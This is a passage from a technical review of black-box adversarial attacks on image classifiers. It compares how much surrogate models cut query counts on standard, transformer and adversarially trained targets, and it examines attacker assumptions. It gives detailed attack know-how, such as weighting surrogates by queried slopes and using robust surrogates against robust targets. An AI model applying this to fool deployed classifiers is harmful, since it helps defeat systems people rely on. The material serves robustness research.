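The best way to measure how many queries a surrogate saves is to compare a search method with and without one. Several experiments described earlier made this comparison on undefended ImageNet models. The table gives the reduction in the mean number of queries.

| Search method | What the surrogate adds | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | Tilted directions (P-RGF), one surrogate | 37–61% | not tested |
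| Bandits | Search directions (Subspace Attack), three surrogates | 48–57% | not tested |
| SimBA | Choice of pixels and transfer steps (SimBA++), one surrogate | 61–79% | not tested |
| SimBA | ODS directions, four surrogates | 73% | 51% |
| Bayesian optimisation | Expected loss, one surrogate | 14–32% | not tested |
| Square Attack | Starting perturbation (MCG), one surrogate | 41–70% | 19–32% |
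| NES and AutoZOOM | Transferred starting image, several surrogates | not tested | 23–32% |

Most of the untargeted savings are between 40% and 80%. The lowest are for Bayesian optimisation, which already needed few queries without a surrogate. That doesn't fully explain the low savings, because Square Attack also needs few queries and still benefited greatly from MCG. MCG's savings may be smaller on the full set of ImageNet classes, since its tests covered only ten.

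Better settings could change all of these figures. In the rerun by Lord and colleagues, tuning alone reduced queries as much as most of the surrogates in the table did. The difference a surrogate makes might be larger or smaller if an attacker tuned the searches with and without it separately.

The savings are less certain when surrogate attacks are compared with the best available attack without a surrogate. Results range from 30% more queries to 70% fewer. RGF with ODS needed 30% more queries than Square Attack, even with four surrogates. TREMBA needed 19% more queries than SignHunter on one target and 11% to 14% fewer on three others, where it also failed more often. On Inception-v3, QueryNet with pretrained surrogates needed 43% fewer queries than Square Attack. Adding MCG to Square Attack produced the largest savings, up to 70%.

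There is less evidence for targeted attacks. Adding a surrogate to the same search saved 19% to 51% of queries on ImageNet. TREMBA used 88% to 93% fewer queries than NES, but NES is a weak baseline, and TREMBA did much worse than Square Attack in the later targeted tests on Inception-v3. For an undefended ImageNet model, the evidence therefore supports savings of about 40% to 80% in untargeted attacks and 20% to 50% in targeted ones, compared with the same search without a surrogate.

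## Why does a surrogate unlike the target help less?

Most of the query reductions reported so far come from surrogates that resemble their targets, with both being convolutional networks trained on similar photographs to recognize the same classes. A less similar surrogate usually has a lower alignment α with the target, and a short calculation gives the resulting increase in queries.

### One step along the surrogate's gradient

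Suppose the attacker moves the image a small distance η along the surrogate's gradient. To first order, the target's loss rises by

η · α · ‖∇L‖

where ∇L is the target's gradient. A white-box attacker would gain η·‖∇L‖, so α is the share of the white-box gain that the surrogate delivers. In an ℓ∞ attack, which follows only the signs of the gradient, the share is 2p − 1. Here p is the fraction of the target gradient's total absolute value that lies on entries where the surrogate has the right sign. With p at 55%, the step delivers 10% of the white-box gain.

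The gain per step is proportional to α, but the number of random queries that the surrogate replaces is proportional to α². The table compares two alignments for Inception-v3, where D = 268,203. The last row assumes a linear loss and a white-box attacker who needs to move the image by 1.

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the white-box gain per step | 10% | 2% |
| Random directions needed for an equally good estimate | about 2,700 | about 107 |
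| Distance to misclassification along the surrogate's gradient | 10 | 50 |

The usual ℓ2 bound for Inception-v3 is 16.4, so in this example a transfer attack without queries works at α = 0.1 and fails at α = 0.02. The surrogate with α = 0.02 is still useful to an attacker who can query, because its alignment is about ten times that of a typical random direction and testing it takes only a query or two.

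### Alignment isn't the only factor

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive the same first-order formula and use it to explain why some attacks transfer better than others. They measure three things:

- the alignment of the two models' gradients
- the size of the target's gradient, which determines how much damage a step of a given length can do, whichever surrogate it comes from
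- the variance of the surrogate's loss when it is retrained on different samples of the same kind of data, which is high if an attack exploits quirks of one particular surrogate

One of their experiments used classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on a different 5,900. The attacker made no queries. For every learning algorithm, from linear classifiers to small neural networks, they trained a more complex and a less complex version, mostly by changing how strongly training penalised complexity.

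When the gradients of the surrogate and target were better aligned, their adversarial perturbations were more similar, and transferred attacks came closer to the white-box error rate. Attacks crafted on less complex surrogates transferred better on average, and the loss of these surrogates varied less between training sets. Less complex targets had smaller gradients and were harder to fool.

This doesn't mean that attackers should choose small or old networks as surrogates, because Demontis and colleagues compare complexity only within one learning algorithm, and VGG-16 was the weakest of LeBA's four surrogates on ImageNet. The size of the gradient can also mislead, since doubling all of a model's class scores doubles the gradient of the margin between two classes without changing any prediction. The relevant quantity is the margin divided by the size of its gradient, which approximates the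 distance to the decision boundary.

If few attacks transfer to an unfamiliar target, the surrogate may be badly aligned with the target, or the target may be hard to attack. Attacking the same target without a surrogate helps distinguish between these explanations.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, while a vision transformer divides the image into patches and learns how they relate. Xu and colleagues attacked both kinds of network with surrogates (PARS-OPT) and without them (ARS-OPT). The table shows how much the surrogates reduced the mean ℓ2 distance after the same number of queries. ConViT is a transformer with some convolutional features, and the CLIP model uses a transformer to process images.

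| Target | Surrogates | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 70% | 59% |
| Swin Transformer | ResNet-50 | 30% | 31% |
| Swin Transformer | ResNet-50 and ConViT | 70% | 55% |
| CLIP | ResNet-50 | 45% | 52% |
| CLIP | ConViT | 56% | 56% |
| CLIP | ResNet-50 and ConViT | 61% | 65% |

As a surrogate, ResNet-50 helped about half as much against Swin Transformer as Inception-ResNet-v2 did against Inception-v4. Without surrogates, the attack ended at a similar fraction of the perturbation bound on both targets, so the difference isn't just that Swin Transformer is harder to attack. Adding ConViT as a second surrogate closed most of the gap. But ResNet-50 may also be a weaker surrogate than Inception-ResNet-v2 for reasons unrelated to architecture, and there is no result for ConViT alone on Swin Transformer. On CLIP, ConViT alone did only moderately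 better than ResNet-50 alone.

A mismatch between surrogate and target matters more when the attacker has a good alternative to the surrogate. If half the length of the target's gradient survives projection onto a smooth space of 9,408 dimensions, random directions from that space match a surrogate with α = 0.02 after about 15 queries, compared with 107 for random directions from the full image space. In untargeted attacks with random directions from a space of this size, adding Inception-ResNet-v2 as a surrogate still reduced the final distance on Inception-v4 from 3.9 to 3.5, but adding ResNet-50 increased the distance on Swin Transformer from 4.0 to 4.3.

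BASES had a similar problem with ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer. In its label-only test, Cai and colleagues attacked 100 images, aiming for a chosen class. They stored adversarial images from a weight search against VGG-19, then tried them on six other models. The stored images fooled the five convolutional models almost every time. On ViT-L-16, the first stored image succeeded 18% of the time, and trying the rest raised the success rate to 63%.

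The ensemble contained one close relative of this target, ViT-B-16, but it was the only transformer among 20 surrogates. Suppose all 20 gradients are perpendicular to each other, the relative's has an alignment of 0.1 with the target's, and the others have none. An equal mixture would then have an alignment of 0.1/√20, or 0.022, and would replace only a twentieth as many random queries as the relative's gradient alone. An attacker with access to ViT-L-16's scores could have detected that the relative was better aligned and raised its weight. In this test the weights followed VGG-19's scores, so the rise to 63% came from repeated attempts, not from the target's feedback.

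ViT-L-16 may also be harder to fool in general. Zheng and colleagues found that ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, a recent convolutional network, resisted query attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, which they attribute to smoother decision boundaries. But BASES fooled a larger ConvNeXt almost every time, as it did four other models, so a smooth boundary probably doesn't fully explain ViT-L-16's resistance.

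Differences between convolutional networks seem to matter less. Yan and colleagues used AlexNet and four VGG networks as surrogates for Subspace Attack in untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10. The method reduced the mean number of queries, relative to the bandit attack, by 45% on a wide residual network, 52% on a 272-layer PyramidNet, and 33% on GDAS, an architecture found by automatic search. The reduction was smallest on GDAS, but GDAS was also the easiest of the three to attack without surrogates.

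### Surrogates trained on other images

Yan and colleagues trained these surrogates on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 images that doesn't overlap with the target's training data. They then repeated the attack on the wide residual network with surrogates trained on more images. Each cell gives the mean number of queries over successful attacks and the failure rate.

| Surrogates' training images | Without dropout | With up to 50% dropout |
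|---|---|---|
| 2,000, none shared with the target | 519, 9.6% | 392, 0.3% |
| 10,000, none shared with the target | 239, 3.2% | 212, 0.3% |
| 50,000, the target's own training set | 59, 1.4% | 111, 0.2% |

A surrogate can help without sharing the target's training data. Even surrogates trained on 2,000 images, when combined with dropout, clearly improved on the bandit attack, which averaged 713 queries and failed on 1.2% of images.

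The table doesn't show how much sharing helps, because the last row changes both the number of images and the overlap. In the first two rows, which have no overlap, the larger set alone cut the mean by 54% without dropout. Yan and colleagues attribute the improvement to surrogates that generalise better. In the digit experiments by Demontis and colleagues, surrogates trained on a fifth of the images transferred about as well as those trained on all of them, which suggests that an attacker can manage with little data.

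In both cases, the surrogate and target were trained on the same kind of images. CG-Attack's advantage was smaller when the two were trained on separate CIFAR-10 classes, which suggests that a surrogate trained on different objects may do worse.

### Other tasks and labels

ImageNet classifiers also help against CLIP, despite its different training. Within 10,000 queries, PARS-OPT succeeded on 69.1% of images with ConViT and 78.8% with ConViT and ResNet-50, up from 30.7% for ARS-OPT without a surrogate. ResNet-50 reduced the distance by a larger share on CLIP than on Swin Transformer, although CLIP differs from ResNet-50 in training data and objective as well as architecture. The effects of these differences evidently aren't simply additive. One possible reason is that the attack made less progress on CLIP without surrogates, which left more room for improvement.

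This test doesn't cover a mismatch in labels, because CLIP had to choose among the same 1,000 class names as the surrogates. Google's Cloud Vision service is a better test of that, because it returns labels for objects, places, activities and products, and an attacker doesn't know the full list. Cai and colleagues attacked 100 images with their 20 ImageNet classifiers and an ℓ∞ bound of 12/255. They changed the service's top label on 91% of the images, with an average of 2.9 queries.

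This was an easy goal, since any new top label counted as a success, including a broader or narrower name for the same object. The experiment also had no comparison without surrogates, so it shows that the attack works across label sets but not how many queries the surrogates saved. A mismatch should matter more in targeted attacks. If a surrogate doesn't have the desired class, the attacker can't compute a gradient towards that class and has to use a related class or match internal features.

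### What queries can repair

Queries can correct a poor weighting of the surrogates' gradients. Suppose three surrogates have perpendicular gradients, whose alignments with the target's gradient are 0.2, 0 and −0.1. Adding them with equal weights gives an alignment of 0.06. If the attacker instead measures the slope along each one, which takes four queries, and uses the slopes as weights, the alignment rises to 0.22. BASES keeps all its weights at zero or above, so it can give the third gradient no weight but can't reverse it, which limits its alignment to 0.2.

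Even with the best weights, the three gradients capture only 5% of the target gradient's squared length. The other 95% lies outside the space they span. This may not matter if the attack succeeds quickly, but it does once the attack has gone as far as it can within that space, either because the loss curves or because the attack has reached the perturbation bound.

With the weakest surrogates and no dropout, Subspace Attack failed on nearly a tenth of the images, and more feedback about the same few directions didn't help. Dropout added new directions, and the attack then succeeded on nearly all of those images. GFCS also failed on most Inception-v3 images when it used only one surrogate's loss gradient.

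The number of queries an attack needs depends on where its extra directions come from. Yan and colleagues found that adding random vectors to the surrogate gradients didn't help much. Lord and colleagues discuss an earlier attack that resembles GFCS but falls back on ordinary RGF estimates when the surrogate gradients fail. They attribute its much worse results to this choice, because RGF has to search the full image space. ODS directions need fewer queries if the surrogate and the target respond to similar features. Otherwise, random directions are the safer fallback because they don't depend on the surrogate.

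Adding surrogates helps most when they differ from each other. Against the wide residual network, Subspace Attack with dropout averaged 400 queries using VGG-19 alone and 392 using all five surrogates, though the failure rate fell from 0.6% to 0.3%. By contrast, adding ConViT as a second surrogate alongside ResNet-50 more than halved the distance that PARS-OPT reached on Swin Transformer after 2,000 queries. A diverse ensemble still needs suitable weights, as the ViT-L-16 test showed. Fitting the weights to the target's outputs also limits the harm from a bad surrogate, as in the Bayesian optimisation attack.

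### Do all networks learn similar functions?

Surrogates helped in untargeted attacks on transformers, on CLIP, and on a network with an automatically designed architecture, even when the surrogates had learned from only a few thousand other images. Networks this different must share some sensitivity to the same changes in an image. This is a weaker claim than Lord and colleagues' view that networks learn similar functions.

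However, the shared part can be small. Yan and colleagues describe the gradients of different networks as nearly orthogonal, which would be surprising if the networks computed almost the same function. Gradients with an alignment of 0.1 are nearly orthogonal, but that is still about 50 times the alignment expected by chance on Inception-v3.

The overlap is also sometimes too small to be worth using. A ResNet-50 surrogate made the attack on Swin Transformer slightly worse when the random directions already came from a small space, and it slowed the later stages of targeted attacks on ViT. Alignment tends to fall as an attack proceeds, so a surrogate that barely helps at the start can make the attack worse later. Adversarially trained models may share even less with an ordinary surrogate, since Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer better between models trained with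 the same strategy.

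## Why do surrogates help less against adversarially trained targets?

A black-box attack on a robust model can fail because the image has no adversarial example within the perturbation bound, or because the attacker misses one that exists, for instance because the surrogate's gradient points the wrong way. The attacker can't tell from a low success rate alone which of these happened.

### Dividing by white-box success

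The white-box success rate is an estimate of how many images have an adversarial example within the bound. Dividing by it gives the share of those images on which the black-box attack succeeds:

share found = black-box success rate / white-box success rate

Suppose a black-box attack succeeds on 30% of images. If white-box attacks on the same target succeed on every image, the share of vulnerable images the black-box attack finds is 30%, and a better surrogate could help a great deal. If white-box attacks succeed on only 35% of images, that share is 86%, and a better surrogate could add little. White-box attacks can also miss adversarial examples, so using a weak one makes the share look too high.

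In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on two ResNet-50 classifiers, one standard (trained without adversarial examples) and one adversarially trained. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255. Nine of the attacks transfer examples from surrogates without querying the target. Square Attack and the Sign Flip Attack use queries without a surrogate, while BASES and TREMBA use both. All the surrogates were standard models.

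The white-box reference is AutoAttack, a widely used set of strong attacks. It succeeded on 43.8% of images against the robust model, and the last column of the table divides by this figure. GHOST is a transfer attack that randomly varies the surrogate's skip connections.

| Attack | Information used | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | Share found on the robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
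| Square Attack | Up to 1,000 queries | 79.0% | 16.1% | 37% |
| TREMBA | Surrogates, up to about 4,000 queries | 89.6% | 3.6% | 8% |
| BASES | Surrogates, 20 rounds of weight updates | 81.1% | 2.8% | 6% |
| GHOST | One surrogate, no queries | 64.5% | 1.7% | 4% |

BASES succeeded 29 times less often on the robust model than on the standard one. White-box attacks fool the standard model on practically every image but succeed about 2.3 times less often on the robust model, so a shortage of adversarial examples explains a factor of about 2.3. The remaining factor of about 13 comes from BASES failing to find adversarial examples that exist. Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, succeeded 4.9 times less often on the robust model, or about 2.2 times less often after the same adjustment. Robust models are therefore harder to search even without a surrogate, but attacks with standard surrogates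 lose much more.

Larger attack budgets didn't close the gap. With four times as many queries, TREMBA's success rate on the robust model rose only to 5.2%. Djilani and colleagues also quadrupled the budget for BASES, but by adding PGD steps on the surrogates, so that test doesn't show whether more queries would have helped.

The surrogates' contribution to the problem is clearer at a looser bound of 16/255, where nearly every image should have an adversarial example, even for the robust model. TREMBA succeeded on only 32.7% of images against that model and BASES on 13.8%, while both succeeded on more than 99% against the standard model. Doubling the queries raised TREMBA's rate to 37.8% and hardly changed that of BASES.

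Djilani and colleagues also tested a much stronger target, a large Swin Transformer (Swin-L) trained with extensive data augmentation. At 4/255, AutoAttack succeeded on 26.0% of images, Square Attack on 8.7%, and TREMBA and BASES on 1.3% each. Square Attack's success rate was 33% of AutoAttack's, close to the ratio on the robust ResNet-50. The stronger defence thus protects against Square Attack mostly by leaving fewer adversarial examples to find.

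### Less room for error

Even when an adversarial example exists, adversarial training leaves the attacker less room for error. Let r be the distance to the decision boundary along the target's own gradient, and assume that the loss is linear. A white-box attack succeeds if r is at most ε. An attacker who follows a surrogate's gradient with alignment α has to move the image r/α, so the attack succeeds only if

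α ≥ r/ε

Adversarial training increases r, which raises the alignment the attacker needs even if α itself stays the same.

For example, an attacker might have an image of 150,528 numbers, an ℓ2 bound of 5 and a surrogate with α = 0.1. If the boundary is 0.3 away for a standard target and 3 away for a robust one, both are within the bound, so a white-box attack succeeds on both. The black-box attacker measures slopes along perpendicular directions and combines them by projection. The projection formula for surrogate-guided estimates gives the following numbers of random directions needed.

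| | Standard target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment needed | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Random directions without the surrogate | 542 | 54,190 |
| Random directions with the surrogate | 0 | 53,216 |

The surrogate is enough on its own against the standard target, but against the robust one it reduces the number of random directions the attacker needs by less than 2%. These numbers aren't realistic estimates, because real losses curve and searches over smooth directions need far fewer queries. But they show why dividing by white-box success doesn't isolate the effect of a lower α. Images just inside the bound still count as possible successes, even though the attacker needs an almost perfect direction to fool the target on them.

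### Robust surrogates for robust targets

Djilani and colleagues repeated their attacks with robust surrogates. For GHOST, they compared standard and robust versions of the same wide residual network. For BASES, they replaced ten standard surrogates with what appears to be an ensemble of only two robust ones, the robust wide residual network and a smaller Swin Transformer (Swin-B). The table gives success rates at 4/255.

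| Attack and surrogates | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| GHOST, standard | 49.4% | 0.5% |
| GHOST, robust | 18.0% | 8.2% |
| BASES, standard | 81.1% | 1.3% |
| BASES, robust | 17.9% | 12.6% |

Robust surrogates worked better against the robust target and worse against the standard one. Averaged over all the attacks and robust targets, they raised the success rate by about six percentage points. Djilani and colleagues consider this a limited improvement and note that even the best result against Swin-L is only about 12.5%. But AutoAttack reached only 26.0% against Swin-L, so BASES went from 5% to 48% of AutoAttack's success rate.

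BASES had an advantage in this test because Swin-B belongs to the same family as the target and comes from the same training study. GHOST lacked this advantage because its surrogate was a convolutional network and the target was a transformer, but the share it found still rose from 2% to 31%.

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found an even larger benefit at a looser bound. They adversarially trained 36 architectures and compared them with standard versions. Their transfer tests used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, with 2,000 ImageNet images, an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255 and no queries. Each cell gives the target's average accuracy on the adversarial images, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

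| Surrogates | Robust targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Most of the larger robust models classify 60% to 70% of unaltered images correctly. Assuming a starting accuracy of 65%, the success rate against robust targets would be about 80% with robust surrogates and 26% with standard ones.

White-box attacks should almost always succeed at this bound, because PGD had already cut the accuracy of all 36 robust models to 13% or less at 5/255. The difference between 80% and 26% is therefore almost entirely due to the surrogates.

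Awad and colleagues call it a security paradox that robust models produce better attacks, and they warn that widespread adversarial training could make other models easier to fool. But they trained their models to resist changes of only 2/255 and attacked them with changes of 16/255, so their results don't show that adversarial training fails within the bound it was designed for. At 4/255, robust surrogates fooled Swin-L on only a small minority of images.

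### Why robust models resemble each other

Djilani and colleagues measured the alignment between surrogates and targets on 1,000 ImageNet images. The gradients of robust targets had higher cosine similarity with those of robust surrogates than with those of standard ones, even when the robust models differed greatly in architecture and size. A standard surrogate therefore has a lower α against a robust target, even though such a target requires a higher one.

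A possible reason is that standard surrogates and adversarially trained targets rely on different features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues distinguish robust features, which people can see, from non-robust ones, which are imperceptible but still help predict the class. Adversarial training discourages a model from using features that a small change to the input can reverse. If 99% of a standard surrogate's squared gradient norm lies on such features and the robust target does not use them, the cosine similarity between the two models' gradients can be at most 0.1.

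Awad and colleagues looked for this difference with integrated gradients, a method that indicates which pixels contributed most to a prediction by adding up the model's gradients as the image brightens from black to normal. For a photograph of an ostrich, a robust DenseNet relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. A few examples like this illustrate the explanation but don't establish it.

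*RobustBlack* provides better evidence in its tests of LGV, a transfer attack that creates several surrogates by training a model further at a high learning rate. When Djilani and colleagues started from a robust model, this training removed its robustness. AutoAttack fooled all ten LGV surrogates on every image, whereas ten GHOST variants of the same model kept an average robust accuracy of 51.5%. LGV then gained much less than GHOST against robust targets. Against the standard ResNet-50, LGV did almost as well as it did with a standard surrogate (81.3% compared with 87.4%). A surrogate's current robustness therefore seems to matter more than its architecture or earlier training.

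One of the strongest defences in the study combines a robust model with a standard one. AutoAttack succeeded against it on 25.5% of images, slightly fewer than against Swin-L. But GHOST with a standard surrogate succeeded on 1.8%, compared with 0.5% against Swin-L, and most other transfer attacks showed a similar difference. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the standard half of the defence shares weaknesses with standard surrogates. The transfer success rates are low, but the pattern is what we would expect if alignment matters.

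### Smoother and smaller gradients

Robust models may also have smoother gradients that depend more on broad shapes and less on fine texture. According to Zheng and colleagues, adversarial examples transfer better between models trained in the same way because those models share a sensitivity to certain spatial frequencies. The main exception in their tests of standard and robust versions of three architectures was the standard ResNet-50. Examples from all the surrogates fooled it easily, perhaps because it responds to a narrower range of frequencies than the other models.

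Query attacks support this explanation indirectly. AutoZOOM, which searches the latent space of an autoencoder trained on photographs, did much worse than NES on standard ImageNet models. But it did better on a robust ImageNet model that Huang and Zhang attacked, succeeding on 38.8% of images compared with 29.7% for NES. They suspect that low-frequency changes suit robust models better than standard ones. On a robust CIFAR-10 model, the two success rates were closer, at 33.7% and 32.2%. Sharma and colleagues found the same contrast between the two datasets in white-box tests. On ImageNet, adversarial training of the target may therefore make a smoothness prior more useful and a standard surrogate less useful.

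The size of the target's gradient could explain why attacks transfer better from robust surrogates to standard targets than the other way around. Alignment is symmetric, so α is the same whichever of the two models is the surrogate. Yet in tests by Awad and colleagues, robust surrogates cut the accuracy of standard targets to 26.6%, while standard surrogates only cut the accuracy of robust targets to 48.1%.

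The same step is more effective against a target whose gradient is larger relative to the margin between classes, because r is smaller. The lower white-box success rates on robust models suggest that r is larger for them. But none of these experiments measured gradient sizes directly, and the surrogates and targets also had different architectures.

### Which surrogate suits a standard target?

The two studies agree that an attacker should use a robust surrogate against a robust target, but they disagree about standard targets. In *RobustBlack*, replacing standard surrogates with robust ones lowered the success rate on the standard ResNet-50 by an average of 35 percentage points. Part of that drop could come from using fewer surrogates for BASES, but GHOST's success rate also fell sharply, even though it used one surrogate of the same architecture in both tests. Awad and colleagues found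 robust surrogates somewhat better than standard ones against standard targets.

The perturbation bound may explain part of the disagreement. A bound of 16/255 is four times as large as 4/255, so the attacker needs only a quarter of the alignment. A robust surrogate whose gradient is too poorly aligned with a standard target's to work at 4/255 may therefore succeed at 16/255. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues found that their robust surrogates transferred well to a standard ResNet-50 at an intermediate bound of 0.03, or about 8/255.

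A looser bound could explain why robust surrogates catch up with standard ones, but not why they do better. The strength of the robust surrogates' adversarial training may matter. Awad and colleagues trained their models to resist changes of 2/255, while the robust surrogates in *RobustBlack* come from a leaderboard that tests models at 4/255. Light training could remove features peculiar to one model while keeping many that standard models share, whereas stronger training might remove the shared features too.

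Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that targeted attacks transferred better from slightly robust surrogates than from standard ones. According to Djilani and colleagues, the paper also found that adversarial examples made on standard networks did not transfer to adversarially trained ones. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) linked the benefit of mild adversarial training to the surrogate's smoothness and to how similar its gradients are to the target's.

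Architecture also affects the choice of surrogate. Awad and colleagues found that standard surrogates transferred well to close relatives, for example from a small DenseNet or vision transformer to a larger model of the same type. A standard surrogate is therefore reasonable when the target is a standard model from a known family. A lightly robust surrogate may be better when the family is unknown and the bound is loose. An experiment would have to vary the strength of the training and the size of the bound separately to confirm this.

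### Does a prior still save queries?

Huang and Zhang compared query attacks with and without surrogates on the same two robust targets, a ResNeXt on CIFAR-10 and another on ImageNet. The surrogate in each case was a robust residual network. The attacks were untargeted, with ε = 0.03125 and a budget of 50,000 queries.

Each cell gives the success rate and the approximate mean number of queries over successful attacks. The published averages include a penalty for failures, which the table removes.

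| Attack | Surrogate | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | None | 32.2%, 16,200 | 29.7%, 10,200 |
| AutoZOOM | None | 33.7%, 5,500 | 38.8%, 4,000 |
| P-RGF | Robust | 22.4%, 3,800 | 32.5%, 270 |
| TREMBA | Robust | 42.7%, 2,500 | 49.6%, 5,300 |

TREMBA uses NES to search its generator's embedding, so comparing it with NES in pixel space gives an idea of how much the generator helps. TREMBA's success rate was 11 percentage points higher on CIFAR-10 and 20 points higher on ImageNet, and it used fewer queries per success on both. Huang and Zhang don't give white-box success rates for these targets, so it isn't clear how many of the remaining images the attack could have succeeded on.

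P-RGF's results show that a robust surrogate can reduce the number of queries but also lower the success rate. On ImageNet, P-RGF succeeded slightly more often than NES and used about 97% fewer queries in its successful attacks. On CIFAR-10, it failed on many images for which NES succeeded. Robustness may not be the reason, because P-RGF also succeeded less often than NES against an undefended MNIST network in the same paper (68.5% of images versus 97.9%).

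NES is a weak baseline, but *RobustBlack* compares TREMBA and BASES with a stronger one, Square Attack. With standard surrogates, both did far worse than Square Attack on every robust model. TREMBA did worse even though it could make about four times as many queries, so a good search method helped more than its surrogates did.

Robust surrogates reversed the ranking on Swin-L, where BASES succeeded on 12.6% of images with 20 rounds of weight updates, compared with 8.7% for Square Attack with up to 1,000 queries. GHOST reached 8.2%, almost matching Square Attack, with a single robust surrogate and no queries. Square Attack would probably find more adversarial examples with more queries, and an attacker could combine the two approaches by starting it from the transferred image.

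Results from other attacks are mixed but fit this pattern. Against robust models, the Simulator Attack did worse than the bandit attack, while Brunner and colleagues' attack benefited from a pair of surrogates that included an adversarially trained one.

An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is robust can test both kinds of surrogate if the target returns scores. The attacker queries the image and a point a short step along each surrogate's gradient, then calculates the slope of the target's score in each direction. The ratio of the slopes equals the ratio of the surrogates' alignments with the target's gradient, because the size of that gradient cancels out. These three queries are enough to choose the better surrogate for the next step, though the attacker may have to repeat the test as the alignments change during the attack.

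## What must the attacker already have for these attacks to work?

To choose between two surrogates with three queries, an attacker must already have both models and get accurate scores from the target. Most reported query counts depend on similar conditions. In those evaluations, the attacker usually has a surrogate trained for the same task, on similar images and with the same list of classes. Nobody monitors the queries, and the attacker can do as much computation between them as the method requires.

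### Sorting attacks by what they require

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by what the attacker needs. They ask four questions:

1. Can the attacker query the target before submitting the final image?
2. Does the target return only a label, the scores of its top few classes, or all its scores?
3. How far do the attacker's data overlap with the target's training data, in images and in labels?
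4. Does the attacker have enough data to train a useful model?

Downloaded surrogates complicate the questions of how much data the attacker has and how good it is. If an attacker has only a downloaded model, Suya and colleagues count the quantity of data as zero but judge its quality by the data used to train that model. An ImageNet surrogate used against an ImageNet target therefore counts as complete overlap. Because Suya and colleagues compare distributions rather than individual images, a surrogate trained on separate images of the same kind also counts as complete overlap.

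The table shows where they place some of the main methods that use queries.

| Target returns | What the attacker has beforehand | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | Nothing | NES, bandits, SimBA, Square Attack |
| All scores | Surrogates trained on similar data | P-RGF, Subspace Attack, ODS, GFCS, TREMBA, LeBA, BASES |
| All scores | Limited similar data for training a generator | AutoZOOM, AdvFlow, CG-Attack |
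| All scores | Plenty of similar data | Meta Attack, Simulator Attack |
| Top few scores | Nothing | A version of NES |
| Label only | Nothing | Boundary attack, Sign-OPT |
| Label only | A few similar images | Papernot's substitute training |

The survey's categories are coarse. It groups TREMBA, whose generators Huang and Zhang trained on 49,000 images, with GFCS, which needs no training images. It also lists Brunner's version of the boundary attack among attacks that need nothing beforehand, although that version can use a surrogate. Newer attacks such as SQBA and Prior-OPT use surrogates against targets that return only labels, a combination that had few entries in 2023.

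The survey found no attacks designed for an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resemble the target's training data, and only one designed for a target that returns only its top few scores. Suya and colleagues consider both situations common in practice. An attacker can easily collect related images from the internet but can rarely sample from a company's private training data, and commercial services usually return only some of their scores.

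### Giving every attack the same information

New attacks often look better than older ones because they use more information. Tashiro and colleagues compared RGF combined with ODS, which used four surrogates, against Square Attack, which used none. Suya and colleagues repeated the setup and added Hybrid-Square, a simple way for Square Attack to use the same surrogates. It first submits adversarial examples made on the surrogates, then runs Square Attack on the images whose examples failed to transfer.

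| Attack | Mean queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no surrogates | 2,317 | 100% |
| RGF with ODS | 1,242 | 97.7% |
| Hybrid-Square | 117 | 100% |

These are probably targeted attacks, since the untargeted ones in Tashiro's tests averaged fewer than 100 queries. Hybrid-Square needed 91% fewer queries than RGF with ODS. If the images that failed to transfer were of average difficulty for Square Attack, Hybrid-Square's mean of 117 queries implies that about 95% of images transferred on the first query. The comparison still isn't quite equal, because RGF with ODS could also have started by trying the transferred images.

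A second experiment measured how much scores help the attacker. In a targeted attack, the desired class may be missing from the few classes that the target reports. Ilyas and colleagues had adapted NES to this problem by starting from an image of the desired class and gradually making it resemble the original, while keeping the desired class among those reported. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack in the same way and allowed 100,000 queries, with the target returning only its top class and that class's score. Their version clearly beat NES, but the Sign Flip Attack, which uses only the label, mostly did better than either.

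At 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded on 20% of images, while attacks that saw all the scores succeeded on nearly all images. The query count of a targeted attack with full scores is therefore a poor guide to its performance against a service that returns only a few. Limiting the scores hurts untargeted attacks less, because the true class stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds.

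### Is access to both scores and surrogates realistic?

Lord and colleagues call this question controversial and take no side. They study the setting because other researchers do, and they want to show how easy the attack is once the attacker has even one surrogate. They also use GFCS as evidence that separately trained networks resemble each other. For that purpose it doesn't matter whether a real attacker could see the scores, because the scores only measure whether a direction taken from one network works on another.

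Cai and colleagues present BASES as a practical threat. Surrogates are easy to get for image classification, since one public software library offered 56 ImageNet classifiers when they wrote. They also limited the attack to 50 queries per image because legitimate users of many services can't make thousands. Suya and colleagues describe a case where many queries would be realistic. A company may install an encrypted model on a customer's hardware, where the customer can query it without limit but can't read its parameters.

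The main argument against these attacks being practical is that many conditions must hold at once. A company's training data and classes are often private, and its service may return only a few scores. An attacker without a suitable surrogate could try to copy the target, but Suya and colleagues cite a recent method that needs at least four million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 model. They also point out that image classification isn't a security-critical application, and that there is little evidence that researchers could use results on images to choose attacks on malware classifiers. They cite an analysis of real incidents that found attackers prefer cheap methods that are easy to automate.

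Low query counts on ImageNet models are better evidence about neural networks than about the security of any particular service. To show a practical threat, researchers have to attack a service whose model and data they don't know.

### What the commercial test counted as success

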